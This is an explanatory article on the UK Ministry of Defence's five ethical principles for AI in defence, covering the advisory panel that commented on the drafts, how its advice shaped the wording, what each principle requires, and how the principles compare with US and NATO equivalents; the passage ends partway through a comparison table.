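# The UK Ministry of Defence's five ethical principles for AI and the panel that advised on them

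## What are the five principles, and what was the panel that advised on them?

The five ethical principles for AI in defence are standards that the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) set for its own use of artificial intelligence in June 2022. They form Annex A of *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy statement of 13 pages, and each has a headline sentence and a few paragraphs of explanation. From March 2021 a group of outside experts and senior officials, the AI Ethics Advisory Panel, commented on the drafts. In plain words the principles are these:

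- Human-centricity: the MOD must assess how an AI system affects people, for better and for worse, over the system's whole life.
- Responsibility: human beings answer for what an AI system does, and the MOD must make clear who they are and how they control it.
- Understanding: people who work with an AI system must understand it and its outputs well enough for their role, and its designers must build in the means to do so.
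- Bias and harm mitigation: those responsible for a system must act in advance to reduce the risk of unexpected or unintended bias and harm.
- Reliability: the MOD must be able to show that its AI systems are reliable, robust and secure.

The MOD defines AI broadly, as a family of technologies that let machines do tasks which normally need human or biological intelligence, especially when the machines learn those tasks from data. The principles therefore apply to office software as well as weapons, and to any vehicle or network that contains AI.

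The five principles are still in force. In October 2025 Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told Parliament that all defence AI projects must deal with safety, ethics and law in line with them (Parallel Parliament's *Defence*, 2025, a website's copy of parliamentary records). The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1*, an internal directive of November 2024, sets out detailed instructions for staff. Each major part of the ministry has also nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer, whose job, according to the ministry, is to make sure that the organisation has processes for addressing every principle.

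### The law around the principles

The principles are policy and do not change the MOD's legal duties. In war, the most important of those duties come from international humanitarian law, also known as the law of armed conflict. That law has four core principles. Distinction requires forces to aim attacks at combatants and military targets, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the likely harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Humanity forbids causing suffering that serves no military purpose. Military necessity allows only the force needed for a legitimate military purpose. The human-centricity principle also includes military necessity as a factor to consider when the MOD weighs effects on people.

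Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful before adopting them. The MOD carries out these "Article 36 reviews" on AI weapons as on any others.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The MOD's policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. The MOD gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, where the ship's defences may have to open fire faster than a human could react. The MOD also states that the UK has no "fully autonomous" weapons and does not intend to develop any. Under the MOD's own test, this does not rule out a weapon that fires with nobody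 supervising it at that moment.

### A policy to speed up adoption

The MOD released the policy on 15 June 2022 alongside its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, and meant people to read the two together. In the strategy, the larger document, the MOD committed to adopting AI "at pace and scale", counted more than 200 AI research and development programmes already under way, and warned that those who failed to adapt would fall behind. The policy covers how to adopt AI acceptably.

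Its stated aim is to "enable – rather than constrain" the use of AI. The MOD explained this by comparing AI to electricity. Planners of a major electrical system start from what they want it to do and deal with safety through design, manufacture, use and disposal, rather than first debating whether something that runs on electricity can be safe. The MOD wanted AI projects to work the same way, with department-wide processes producing safe and responsible results. It regarded early limits as arbitrary and likely to go out of date.

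This helps to explain why the principles contain no list of forbidden uses. The MOD told its teams to explore ambitious options instead of "filtering out ideas" at the design stage, and argued that not using AI might sometimes be unethical. Many of its reasons for caution are practical. Ignoring the risks could lose it public consent, undermine its operations and encourage others to behave irresponsibly. Still, the MOD accepted that some ideas might prove impossible to deliver responsibly. It was concerned that biased training data could lead to discrimination, that delegating decisions to a machine could open a "responsibility gap" between the system and the commander, and that systems might behave unpredictably in new surroundings or change how the people around them behave.

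The policy's three strands are ethics, safety and law. Only the five ethical principles were new. For safety, the MOD relied on its existing rules and on the Defence Safety Authority, its internal regulator, and for law it relied on existing legal duties and reviews.

### Who wrote the principles

The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, a policy team that the MOD created in 2018, drafted the principles. It already had a set to show when the panel first met, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021) for 1 March.

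The unit's partner was the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body that worked on the responsible use of data and AI and later became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. According to its paper *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), CDEI worked on developing the principles, helping the MOD create the panel, and putting the principles into practice. It began by helping with a wide consultation, which it wanted to include critics of defence. In some of the workshops, experts from universities, industry and defence imagined possible futures for military AI and discussed how a government might best respond. CDEI concluded from this research that an ethical framework should build on existing military doctrine, law and lines of accountability, and should cover a system from procurement to deployment. Because CDEI was part of government, outside opinion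 had to come from the consultation and the panel.

The MOD's accounts of its consultation differ. At the panel's first meeting, in March 2021, the MOD said it had consulted more than 120 individuals from more than 80 organisations over more than a year. In the policy, published in June 2022, it said it had consulted more than 100 expert stakeholders over more than 18 months. The two headcounts are compatible, though the later one is vaguer. The durations are harder to reconcile, because a consultation already more than a year old in March 2021 would have passed two years by June 2022 if it had continued. The passage in the policy may date from autumn 2021, which could explain the discrepancy. According to the MOD's minutes of 7 October 2021, officials then expected to publish in the week of 18 October, and the final policy still refers to the "Defence AI Strategy 2021".

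According to a footnote in the policy, researchers read the literature and held individual and group interviews, roundtables and workshops. The participants came from defence, industry, universities, civil society, law and government, and included frontline military personnel. The researchers then tested the principles on hypothetical military uses of AI and on the typical life of a defence AI system. Some of this work reached the panel. The MOD's minutes of 26 March 2021 describe a CDEI paper that set out the main ethical risks and applied each principle to a set of use cases.

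In the same footnote, the MOD promised more detail in a joint report with CDEI, due in 2022. That report does not seem to have been made public. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023) for 15 September show that CDEI later brought findings to the panel, but these came from a separate series of workshops with three MOD project teams on how they were applying the principles. Without the joint report, outsiders cannot tell what the hundred or so people advised, or whether the drafters followed their advice. The panel is easier to study because the MOD has released redacted minutes of its meetings.

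CDEI's summary, published on the same day as the policy, has a longer version of the reliability principle. In it, AI systems must be "safe" as well as reliable, robust and secure, with regular monitoring, audit and evaluation. The policy's headline omits the word "safe" and the clause about monitoring. CDEI may have worked from an earlier draft.

### The panel's remit and standing

Under its terms of reference, an undated Ministry of Defence (MOD) document that seems to be from 2020, the panel is to provide expert advice, scrutiny and challenge on everything to do with ethical AI in defence. The MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) repeats that wording, so the remit has stayed the same on paper. The panel has no decision-making power, is not a formal board of the ministry and has no statutory basis. The MOD does not have to take its advice.

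The MOD chose members by invitation only, for their expertise in AI development, AI ethics, military ethics and international law. The terms of reference set the expected commitment at about two hours a quarter. Members could talk in public about military AI in general, but could not reveal panel discussions beyond what the MOD had released. The MOD originally did not intend to publish the minutes, though they would be open to freedom of information requests, and it did not agree to publish them routinely until September 2023.

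A senior official always chaired the panel. Sir Stephen Lovegrove, then the Permanent Secretary, the MOD's most senior civil servant, chaired the first meeting shortly before leaving to become National Security Adviser. By October 2021 the chair was Laurence Lee, the Second Permanent Secretary, who had also become the overall lead for AI ethics policy. Annex B of the policy describes the panel as an "informal advisory board" to the Second Permanent Secretary. Lee therefore chaired the panel that advised him and was responsible for the policy it discussed. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which had drafted the principles, served as the panel's secretariat and prepared its briefing papers.

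Annex B lists 15 members as of June 2022.

| Group | Members and their posts |
|---|---|
| Officials and officers | Laurence Lee, Second Permanent Secretary (chair); Dame Angela McLean, Chief Scientific Adviser; Polly Scully, Director for Strategy; Lieutenant General Roly Walker, Deputy Chief of the Defence Staff; Dominic Wilson, Director General for Security Policy |
| Academics | Dapo Akande, Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict; Peter Lee, applied ethics, Portsmouth; Gopal Ramchurn, Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, Southampton; Mariarosaria Taddeo, Oxford Internet Institute; David Whetham, military ethics, King's College London |
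| Industry | Nick Colosimo, BAE Systems; Tabitha Goldstaub, CognitionX; Darrell Jaya-Ratnam, DIEM Analytics |
| Civil society | Richard Moyes, Article 36 |
| Foreign defence ministry | Merel Ekelhof, exchange officer at the US Department of Defense's Joint AI Center, in a personal capacity |

A third of the members worked for the MOD, and some of the others had ties to defence. Colosimo works for Britain's largest arms manufacturer, and Taddeo held an ethics fellowship from the MOD's research laboratory. Moyes was the only member from a campaigning organisation, which is named after the treaty article on weapons reviews. These ties don't make the panel's advice worthless, and several members criticised the first draft quite sharply. The minutes of the first meeting attribute remarks on the draft to Taddeo, Moyes, Ekelhof, Colosimo, Ramchurn, Peter Lee, Jaya-Ratnam, Akande and McLean. In King's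 College London's *King's academic advises government on the ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Whetham called the principles "a good foundation from which to build", with much work left to do on applying them.

The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2022) for 5 July record that members broadly preferred to remain a "community of expertise" without formal powers, because this protected their independence and allowed open discussion. They also noted that formal policy-making powers would oblige them to declare interests in companies. This was an odd reason, since the terms of reference already required members to disclose conflicts of interest. The terms also promised that the MOD would publish these disclosures, but Annex B lists only names and posts. The MOD's minutes of 19 April 2023 record Peter Lee insisting that members should not have to answer for the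 ministry's actions, and the official in the chair supporting the panel's role as an "independent, critical friend". The MOD controlled nearly everything about the panel's set-up, so any independence the panel had came from its members. Six of the ten outside members of 2022 were still attending in December 2025, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), though the MOD had yet to confirm who would chair the panel in future.

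The panel appears to have played a more modest part in developing the principles than the Ministry of Defence suggests on its web page about the panel, which says the members' expertise "underpinned" the work. The panel first met after a year of consultation, when all five principles had already been drafted, and it held three meetings before publication.

The MOD states in Annex B that the panel was also not involved in creating the department's policies on autonomous weapons or AI safety (here meaning protection against accidents and injury). The policy on autonomous weapons is Annex C of the same document, directly after the list of panel members, so a casual reader could easily assume that Moyes, Ekelhof and the others had advised on the rules for weapons that choose their own targets. Their advice went into the ethical principles and ways of applying them.

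## How did the panel's advice change the draft?

The panel's comments seem to have changed the wording of the principles considerably but their structure very little. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit brought five draft principles to the first meeting, on 1 March 2021. The five that the MOD published in June 2022 covered the same subjects in the same order, though two had new names. According to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2021) minutes for 1 March, the unit asked the panel a question about each draft principle.

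| Draft principle | The MOD's question | Members' main requests | What the MOD did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity | Does the wording differ enough from international humanitarian law? | Make it clearer; include military necessity | Renamed it human-centricity; included military necessity |
| Accountability | Does wording about varying levels of human control dilute it? | Separate responsibility, accountability and control | Renamed it responsibility; kept all three together |
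| Explainability or understanding | Which of the two sets a higher bar? | Describe the level needed for different uses | Chose understanding; described kinds of knowledge, but not use by use |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Is it too narrow, at the expense of wider harms from military action? | Widen "harm"; stress bias less; rename it "equitable and safe" | Kept the name; named several kinds of harm |
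| Reliability | Would words about safety or trust improve it? | Leave out trust | Left both words out of the headline |

In three of these questions, on humanity, accountability and harm, the unit pointed to weaknesses that panel members later criticised, so the drafters evidently had doubts before the panel gave its advice.

The evidence has large gaps. The MOD has not published any of the drafts, and its terms of reference forbid members to share them without permission. The campaign group Drone Wars UK obtained the minutes through a freedom of information request, but officials had blacked out parts of them. The six documents listed in the group's *Military AI* (2023) include no draft. The minutes for 1 March give the initials of most speakers, but those for 26 March only list topics, so outsiders cannot tell who raised them or what the panel concluded. Members also commented in writing,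 and those comments are not public either. King's College London credits Whetham with "vital insight" that helped shape the principles, yet none of the remarks from 1 March carries his initials and he missed the second meeting. He may have contributed in writing.

Anyone reconstructing the first draft therefore has to work from the questions and the criticism. Where the final text matches a suggestion, the MOD may already have had the same idea or taken it from one of the hundred or so other people it consulted. The best direct testimony is Taddeo's evidence to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023), in which she described giving very specific feedback on wording and said that the panel's feedback had so far been "taken very seriously".

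### Humanity becomes human-centricity

Taddeo thought the humanity principle was risky because nobody would dispute that AI must be used humanely. She also thought it could distract people from the wide range of uses the principles had to cover. Moyes and Jaya-Ratnam agreed it was a problem, finding it unclear and too close to international humanitarian law. Humanity is also a core principle of that law, so soldiers who saw the word in an ethics policy could reasonably wonder whether the MOD was repeating the law or changing it.

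One suggestion was to ask instead what justifies using AI, or not using it, given military necessity. It is not attributed to anyone in the minutes, but it resembles "justified and overridable uses", the first principle in the framework that *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence* (Taddeo, McNeish and colleagues, 2021) proposed later that year. Ekelhof also wanted military necessity in the principle, but without the language of humanitarian law, which would have been difficult because military necessity is a term from that law. Akande, an international lawyer, saw no harm in a shared vocabulary as long as the MOD's standard was no lower than the law's. McLean, the MOD's Chief Scientific Adviser, wanted the drafters to clarify the phrase "where reasonably possible", which could cover many outcomes.

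The second draft still had a humanity principle. According to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2021) minutes for 26 March, the draft also referred to military necessity, and the panel discussed whether to reword those references because they might lead people to confuse the ethical principles with legal ones. Members considered loosening the focus on respect for humans to cover environmental damage and battlefield effects other than physical force. They also discussed whether the MOD might have an ethical obligation to develop some kinds of AI if it could show that ethical outcomes would follow.

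Most of this advice has a counterpart in the published policy. The name "human-centricity" doesn't clash with any core principle of humanitarian law, though nobody proposes it in the legible parts of the minutes. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) kept military necessity as something to take into account, and added environmental impacts as one of the "wider concerns for human kind". It softened the obligation to develop AI, saying instead that there "may be a strong ethical case" for a system that would do good. The MOD paired this with a warning that using some systems may be unethical if the harm to people outweighs the benefits. The phrase that bothered McLean is gone, but the new wording, that effects on people should be "as positive as possible", is hardly more exact.

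The preamble to the principles also matches Akande's condition. In it, the MOD wrote that the principles do not "affect or supersede" existing legal obligations. It mentioned UK law as well as international law, another point the panel had discussed on 26 March.

### Control stays inside responsibility

The panel discussed how to structure the accountability principle. Taddeo argued that responsibility and accountability differ, and that moral responsibility should underpin accountability. Jaya-Ratnam added that defence traditionally distinguishes the two clearly. Moyes wanted to separate accountability from control, meaning a person's ability to direct or stop what a system does.

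The minutes of 1 March also record a proposal to give "meaningful control" its own principle, because the concept is complex enough to need one. The proposal has no initials beside it, but it may have been Taddeo's, since it comes straight after Taddeo's remark and the framework of Taddeo and colleagues has separate principles for human moral responsibility and meaningful human control. Ekelhof agreed that accountability and control should be separate principles, but added that control might not be a relevant concept outside weapons, since people already delegate or automate much of it in other tools.

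Ekelhof's reservation is a fairly good argument against the proposal, because a principle that mattered mainly for weapons would fit poorly in a set that also had to cover office software. The MOD has given no public reason, so it is unknown whether this argument persuaded it. Control was still part of the second principle on 26 March, when the panel discussed whether to explain its benefits more fully, and it stayed there.

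In the published version, a single headline sentence covers human responsibility, accountability for outcomes and the means of human control. The explanation beneath it is closer to what Taddeo had asked for. Humans, as "unique moral agents", must always be responsible for the ethical use of AI, and accountability depends on clear statements of control, responsibility and who owns each risk. The text therefore includes the distinctions panel members wanted, but not the extra principle. This could matter in practice, because project teams would have to make a separate case for control if it were a separate principle.

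On the unit's question about dilution, the MOD kept the idea that the level of human control varies with the context, but called the ability to exercise human judgement over outcomes "essential". On 1 March the panel had heard a suggestion to mention transparency under accountability, since transparency lets people trace who was responsible. The MOD instead put it under understanding and tied it to public consent and collaboration.

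### Understanding instead of explainability

Explainability is a property of a system, the extent to which anyone can give reasons for what it produces, whereas understanding is something a person has. The unit asked which would set the higher standard. The minutes contain only two comments on the draft, and officials completely blacked out one of them, from Colosimo of BAE Systems. The MOD chose "understanding", but there is no evidence that the panel as a whole preferred it.

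The likely reason, judging by the published text, is that many useful systems might have failed a strict reading of an explainability principle. The MOD conceded that some machine learning systems are "black boxes" and difficult to explain fully. It therefore settled for being able to audit either the system or its outputs, to a level that satisfies the people formally accountable.

Moyes, who made the other comment, wanted the MOD to describe what the right level of understanding might look like in different uses. Possibly in reply, the MOD listed kinds of knowledge that a person might need: the general limits of AI, the environments in which a system should or should not operate, and the ways it could fail. It did not connect these to particular jobs or systems. At the second meeting the panel had discussed adding back-office examples to CDEI's use cases, but the MOD left the use cases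 out of the policy.

### What counts as harm

Three members objected to the draft on bias and harm mitigation. Moyes found its concept of harm too narrow. Ramchurn thought it emphasised bias too much, when discriminatory outcomes often come from bad data management or training. Ekelhof complained that the principles read as limitations or burdens and said they should instead describe how to achieve effective and ethical AI.

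Only Ekelhof proposed another name, "equitable and safe". "Equitable" was already one of the US Department of Defense's five AI principles, which GovTech Review's *US DOD adopts ethical principles for AI* lists as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The department had chosen its Joint AI Center, where Ekelhof was on exchange, to coordinate their implementation.

The MOD kept its own name for the principle, but the text contains what look like concessions. Its examples of harm range from poor protection of personal data to unintended military harm from unpredictable systems, and it mentions environmental effects. The MOD also tells staff to curate and manage datasets carefully, which fits Ramchurn's diagnosis. But it still calls discrimination a "particular concern", and it limits the principle to harms "beyond those already accepted under existing ethical and legal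 frameworks". This largely answers the unit's question about wider harms from military action, because the principle does not cover harms that the law of war already permits.

Two other comments were easier to accommodate. Peter Lee advised against the phrase "function creep", the gradual spread of a system to uses it wasn't designed for, because people outside the MOD might not understand it. The published text refers to systems "deployed beyond their original setting", though an editor might have made the same change without his advice. Colosimo argued that where there is a compelling need to automate, the most ethical course is to mitigate errors and harms. The final principle similarly requires mitigation "wherever possible".

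### Reliability without numbers

Jaya-Ratnam made the only recorded comment on the reliability draft. He argued that the principle should not include trust, because trust is hard to quantify and demonstrate. The published version does not require trust, but describes it as something staff can build by understanding a system's performance. The other half of the unit's question was about safety, and the minutes record no answer to it. If CDEI's summary, which has the extra word "safe", comes from an earlier draft, the drafters included the word and later removed it.

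Colosimo's most demanding request was for all five principles to set out acceptable thresholds for how likely a problem could be, and how serious its effects, before the military need for a system no longer justified the risk. The MOD wrote "acceptable performance parameters" into the reliability principle and "performance thresholds" into the one on bias and harm, but gave no figures for either. This is defensible, because a single number could hardly suit both a stores database and a missile defence system. However, the principles also contain no method for weighing risk against need, which the MOD could have described and Colosimo's request implied.

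### Requests about the whole document

Ekelhof asked for a reference to the system lifecycle, from design to disposal, with ethical practice at every stage. The MOD put the lifecycle into the preamble and the headlines of the first two principles, though CDEI's own research had led to a similar conclusion, so the change wasn't due to Ekelhof alone. Peter Lee wanted the MOD to make clear that AI would enter an organisation with existing structures and rigorous testing, and the preamble does refer to existing codes of conduct and regulations. Ramchurn asked the MOD to consider systems that work across national forces and the effect of the principles on allies and possible enemies, with less success. The published principles mention allied forces only among those who need to understand the technology, and don't mention adversaries.

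Ramchurn also wanted the MOD to define AI clearly, either as everything that automates a task or as machine learning alone. Chris Moore-Bick, the official presenting the MOD's work, answered that the ministry used NATO's definition, a system that carries out a task normally requiring human intelligence. Taddeo suggested building on that, because the ethical difficulties begin when AI learns beyond what its developers told it to do. The policy's definition starts much like NATO's but emphasises machines that learn from data. This is one of the closer matches between a member's comment and the published text.

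The request that most plainly failed came from Moyes, who wanted the principles to make clear where they referred to weapons and where to other uses. Lovegrove, the MOD's top civil servant as Permanent Secretary, supported this. He asked for a taxonomy showing which principles affected systems that produce "kinetic effect", meaning physical force, and repeated the need for a careful one when he closed the meeting. The MOD did not write one, and Lovegrove's imminent departure probably hurt its chances. All five principles apply "from battlespace to back office", and although Annex C deals with autonomous weapons separately, it does not sort the principles by type of system.

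Some members and officials also differed over whether ethics would hold the armed forces back. Moyes argued on 1 March that the MOD should not treat lower ethical standards as a military advantage, and that more ethical AI would in many ways be more effective. On 26 March Dominic Wilson, the official in the chair, added an agenda item on how the principles might constrain defence. Officials blacked out two of the four points from that discussion. In the policy, the MOD stated that safe, reliable and responsible use "doesn't impede innovation".

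### October 2021 and the long wait

The panel's third meeting, due on 5 July 2021, took place on 7 October, when the principles were close to final. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2021) minutes record only "minor wording changes" after members' written responses, and Laurence Lee, the new chair, had already shared the text with the defence chiefs. The first principle was still called humanity in late March, so officials either counted its new name as a minor change or introduced it after the October meeting.

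At the meeting, members pressed for openness about their own role by asking the MOD to publish their names, and the unit agreed. Although it didn't concern the content of the principles, this is the best-documented case of the panel getting what it asked for, with a request, a recorded action and a result in Annex B.

The unit also agreed to review the material on autonomous weapons in the forthcoming document. It is unclear what members had said about this material, because officials redacted one of the points in the discussion just before. On 1 November, Baroness Goldie, a defence minister, told the Lords that British forces do not use lethal systems without "context-appropriate human involvement", according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons Systems Debate* (2021). That became the test in the policy. When the panel next met, in July 2022, members discussed a "subtle change of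 focus" to this wording, according to the minutes in the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2022). This suggests that they had earlier seen or expected something different.

Members spent much of the October meeting on how to apply the principles. They discussed an independent board that could check compliance inside defence, how much ethical auditing the MOD needed, and whether head office should lead the work or leave it to development teams. The policy does not provide for an independent body to check ethical compliance. The MOD left oversight to the Second Permanent Secretary and accountable officers inside the ministry, while a separate expert committee would review technical matters.

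An idea that appears in both the panel's discussions and the policy did not necessarily come from the panel. The policy promises an approach that is outward-facing, covers the whole lifecycle and depends on context. The panel discussed these ideas at the same meeting, but Moore-Bick had presented all three to it as the MOD's current thinking.

NATO published its own AI strategy on 22 October, the same week the MOD had planned to release its policy, but the MOD published nothing. NATO's principles included lawfulness, responsibility and accountability. When Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, raised this on 1 November, Goldie admitted that the autumn had "pretty well come and gone" and promised the strategy "in early course", without explaining the delay. Browne was still waiting in May 2022. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report) Debate* (2022), he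 had by then been assured that it would appear before the summer recess, and he complained that the technology was already outpacing the government.

The MOD published the strategy and the policy on 15 June 2022, eight months late. In the ministerial statement to Parliament, *Defence AI Strategy Launch*, Quin (2022) mentioned extensive engagement with government, civil society and allies, but not the panel. Panel members had expected to meet again early in the new year but did not, so any changes the MOD made to the principles during those eight months were made without another panel meeting.

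## What does each principle require?

All five headline sentences in Annex A contain the word "must", but the duties they impose differ greatly in strength. The responsibility principle sets a condition the MOD has to meet before anyone uses a system. The human-centricity principle mainly requires the MOD to assess and consider effects on people. The other three set standards that depend on words like "appropriately" and "suitably", which the MOD does not define.

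| Principle | Operative phrase | Who bears the duty | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centricity | Impact on humans "must be assessed and considered" | Nobody named | "As positive as possible"; military necessity |
| Responsibility | "Human responsibility for AI-enabled systems must be clearly established" | The "designated duty holder", for accepting a system; otherwise nobody named | Level of control varies with context |
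| Understanding | Systems and outputs "must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals" | Staff, according to their role; designers, by implication | "Appropriately"; national security |
| Bias and harm mitigation | "Must proactively mitigate the risk of unexpected or unintended biases or harms" | "Those responsible for AI-enabled systems" | "Wherever possible"; harms already accepted |
| Reliability | "Must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" | Nobody named | "Suitably reliable"; "acceptable performance parameters" |

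Only the headline on bias and harm mitigation identifies who must act, and it describes them just as those responsible for the system. A project team has to use the responsibility principle to find out who they are, so the other four principles partly depend on that one.

### Firm duties on responsibility

Annex A's strictest rule allows "no deployment or use without clear lines of responsibility and accountability". It has no "where possible" qualifier and applies to payroll programs as well as missiles. The MOD must define who is responsible for each element of a system and who owns each risk, from development to decommissioning, and must do so again if it moves the system to a new setting. This could be difficult for a system assembled from several suppliers' parts, and the MOD accepts that some responsibility may lie with the companies that built or integrated them.

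The duty holder, the person who formally takes on the risks of an activity, makes the final check. Duty holders should not accept the arrangements unless they are satisfied that they can exercise control "commensurate with the various risks". The wording is "should" rather than "must", and duty holders judge for themselves whether they have enough control.

Since humans must always be responsible for the ethical use of AI, a commander can't blame the machine. This determines who is responsible for an outcome, but not how much that person must do to control it, so somebody could be fully responsible for a system they barely control. The duty holder's check is the main protection against this.

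### A duty to assess effects on people

Human-centricity covers everyone a system affects, and the MOD includes "targets of military action" among the people it must treat with respect. In practice, respecting targets seems to require someone to assess what the system would do to them and take the findings seriously. It cannot require leaving them all unharmed, because the armed forces may lawfully kill some of them.

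The principle is weaker on what should follow from a bad assessment. The MOD says that using a system "may be unethical" where the harm to people outweighs the benefits, but does not prohibit it. A team that assessed a system carefully, found serious harm and used it anyway would have complied with the headline. Its decision would be harder to reconcile with the explanation, where the MOD calls for "ensuring" that effects are as positive as possible and for giving priority to human life and wellbeing.

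The preamble to Annex A contains a stronger commitment, that the MOD will develop and deploy AI for "demonstrably beneficial" purposes. However, its examples include operational improvements, which nearly every military project would promise.

### Understanding a system that nobody can explain

How much a person must understand depends on their role and the system. This principle's firmer requirements are that staff be suitably trained and that the MOD be able to verify that its systems work as intended.

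If a system is too opaque to explain, an audit of its outputs can be enough. For example, engineers may be unable to explain why a program that labels vehicles in drone footage called a particular lorry a tank, but they can audit its outputs by running it on thousands of pictures with known answers and counting the mistakes.

Such an audit is good evidence only about conditions similar to those in the test, so if none of the pictures contained snow, it reveals little about winter. This is a weakness because the MOD is concerned about unpredictable behaviour in new surroundings. The audit also has no fixed pass mark. It only has to satisfy the people formally accountable, so a cautious officer and a hurried one could reach different verdicts on the same results.

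The MOD limits this option by also requiring that mechanisms to interpret and understand a system be an explicit part of its design throughout its life. A team therefore can't just buy an opaque product, test it and consider the principle met. However, the MOD does not specify how much interpretation the mechanisms must allow.

The duty extends to suppliers, allied forces and civilians, who all need some understanding of what the systems do. The MOD promises to be as transparent with the public as national security permits, but considers absolute transparency neither desirable nor practicable.

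### Harms that existing rules already accept

The bias and harm principle does not cover harms that existing ethical and legal frameworks already accept. If commanders foresee civilian deaths in an attack and judge them proportionate under the law of armed conflict, the principle does not require anyone to reduce them. It does apply when a system mistakes a bus for a troop carrier.

Without this exclusion, the word "unintended" in the headline could have covered foreseen civilian deaths, which military ethicists commonly describe as unintended because the attacker's aim is to destroy the target. Some exclusion was probably unavoidable in a principle that also governs weapons. But if AI allowed a force to attack many more targets, each of them lawfully, total civilian deaths could rise without any of them counting as a harm under this principle. Human-centricity has no such exclusion and would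 still cover these deaths, but it only requires the MOD to weigh them against military necessity. The MOD also does not identify the "ethical frameworks" it has in mind, so it is unclear which harms are excluded when no law addresses them.

The principle requires assessment of all harms within its scope and mitigation "wherever possible". The MOD is stricter about discrimination, where it "must ensure" that its systems do not result in unfair bias. The word "unfair" allows systems to treat groups differently for a good reason, as when a medical program considers age.

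### Reliable within limits

The reliability principle requires AI systems to be "demonstrably" reliable, which means the MOD must have evidence that they work. The MOD must keep reviewing and testing a system's performance parameters, particularly if the system continues to learn or moves to a new setting. The principle also requires security, which includes data protection and defence against cyberattack.

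The standard is flexible, because systems need only be "suitably" reliable, within parameters that someone at the MOD considers acceptable. The MOD explains reliability and security but not robustness, which generally means, to engineers, a system's ability to cope with unusual or hostile conditions.

*What are the UK MOD AI Ethics Principles*, an online training card for developers that the MOD's research laboratory helped to create, omits qualifiers like these. It says that AI must perform as intended "in all circumstances" and must be "transparent and explainable". Both requirements are stricter than those in Annex A, so a developer who read only the card would misunderstand what the MOD agreed to. The card also shortens the fourth principle's name to "Bias Mitigation", though the description still mentions unintended harm.

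### The law and autonomous weapons

The principles don't change the law, so an officer who followed all five would still have no excuse for an unlawful attack. But the principles can add to what the law requires, and a lawful system can fail them, for example because its operators don't understand it.

In Annex C, on lethal autonomous weapons, the MOD rules out a category of system, which it does not do in Annex A. The UK opposes creating and using weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". The MOD says such weapons could not satisfy international humanitarian law or meet the standards in its ethical principles. The principles therefore help to justify the prohibition, but a reader could not derive its exact terms from Annex A, which does not contain the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement".

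The MOD decides case by case whether human involvement should mean live supervision or limits set beforehand. Such limits might cover where a weapon may fire, how long it is active and what kinds of object it may attack. The MOD has published no minimum for either form, so very loose limits could in theory count as involvement. It says it prefers humans and machines to work as a team, and that greater autonomy does not necessarily make a system more capable.

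### A ship under missile attack

The MOD gives the example of a ship defending itself against hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, or roughly 1.7 kilometres a second near sea level. The ship would have less than 20 seconds to respond to a missile first detected 30 kilometres away. The MOD mentions the case only briefly and does not apply the principles to it, but they would work roughly as follows.

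Under human-centricity, the MOD would have to assess the effects on the crew and on anyone nearby, such as airliner passengers or people on a fishing boat beneath falling debris. The case for the system is strong, since a single hit could kill many sailors. This may be a situation where the MOD thinks it would be unethical not to use AI.

Responsibility requires named people to answer for the decision to put the system into service, for its limits and for switching it to automatic fire. Nobody has time to judge each shot, so the captain must exercise judgement earlier, when deciding whether to activate the system and what it may shoot at. The duty holder must be satisfied that these decisions provide enough control.

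The understanding principle would require the operators to know how the system can fail and when to leave it off, perhaps near a busy air route. If the software that classifies radar contacts were too complex to explain, the MOD could audit its outputs in trials and simulations. Bias and harm mitigation would mainly concern the danger of shooting down the wrong aircraft, and would require safeguards and performance thresholds. Reliability would require proof that the system stops missiles and resists jamming or deception. That proof would probably depend heavily on simulation, because the navy can't stage many realistic hypersonic attacks.

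The principles conflict in at least two places. Giving an officer a veto over each shot would strengthen human control, which seems to fit the responsibility principle, but the delay could lead to deaths, and under the human-centricity principle people's lives come first. The MOD resolves this conflict in the policy's main text by arguing that constant live supervision may be an "unnecessary and inappropriate constraint" on performance.

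It gives no such guidance on the conflict between reliability and harm mitigation. Suppose the software gives each radar contact a score for how likely it is to be a missile. Lowering the score at which the system fires will protect the ship from more missiles, but the system will also shoot at more innocent aircraft. Giving priority to human life doesn't resolve the conflict, because there are people on both the ship and the aircraft.

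Annex A has no rule for ranking the principles, and nothing in it suggests that their order indicates priority. When principles conflict, whoever sets the acceptable performance parameters must choose between them. A fixed ranking might well produce bad results, because the principles cover everything from payroll to missile defence. But the MOD could have required teams to record how they resolved such conflicts and why, and Annex A does not require this.

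### The American and NATO principles

The US Department of Defense adopted five AI principles in February 2020, after an advisory board spent 15 months developing them (Department of Defense, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, 2020). NATO adopted six principles in October 2021, modelled largely on the American ones.

| Subject | UK, 2022 | US, 2020 | NATO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
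| Law | In the preamble | Not among the five | Separate principle |
| Effects on people | Separate principle | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Responsibility | Human responsibility, accountability and control | Staff remain responsible and use appropriate judgement and care | Clear human responsibility, with appropriate judgement and care |
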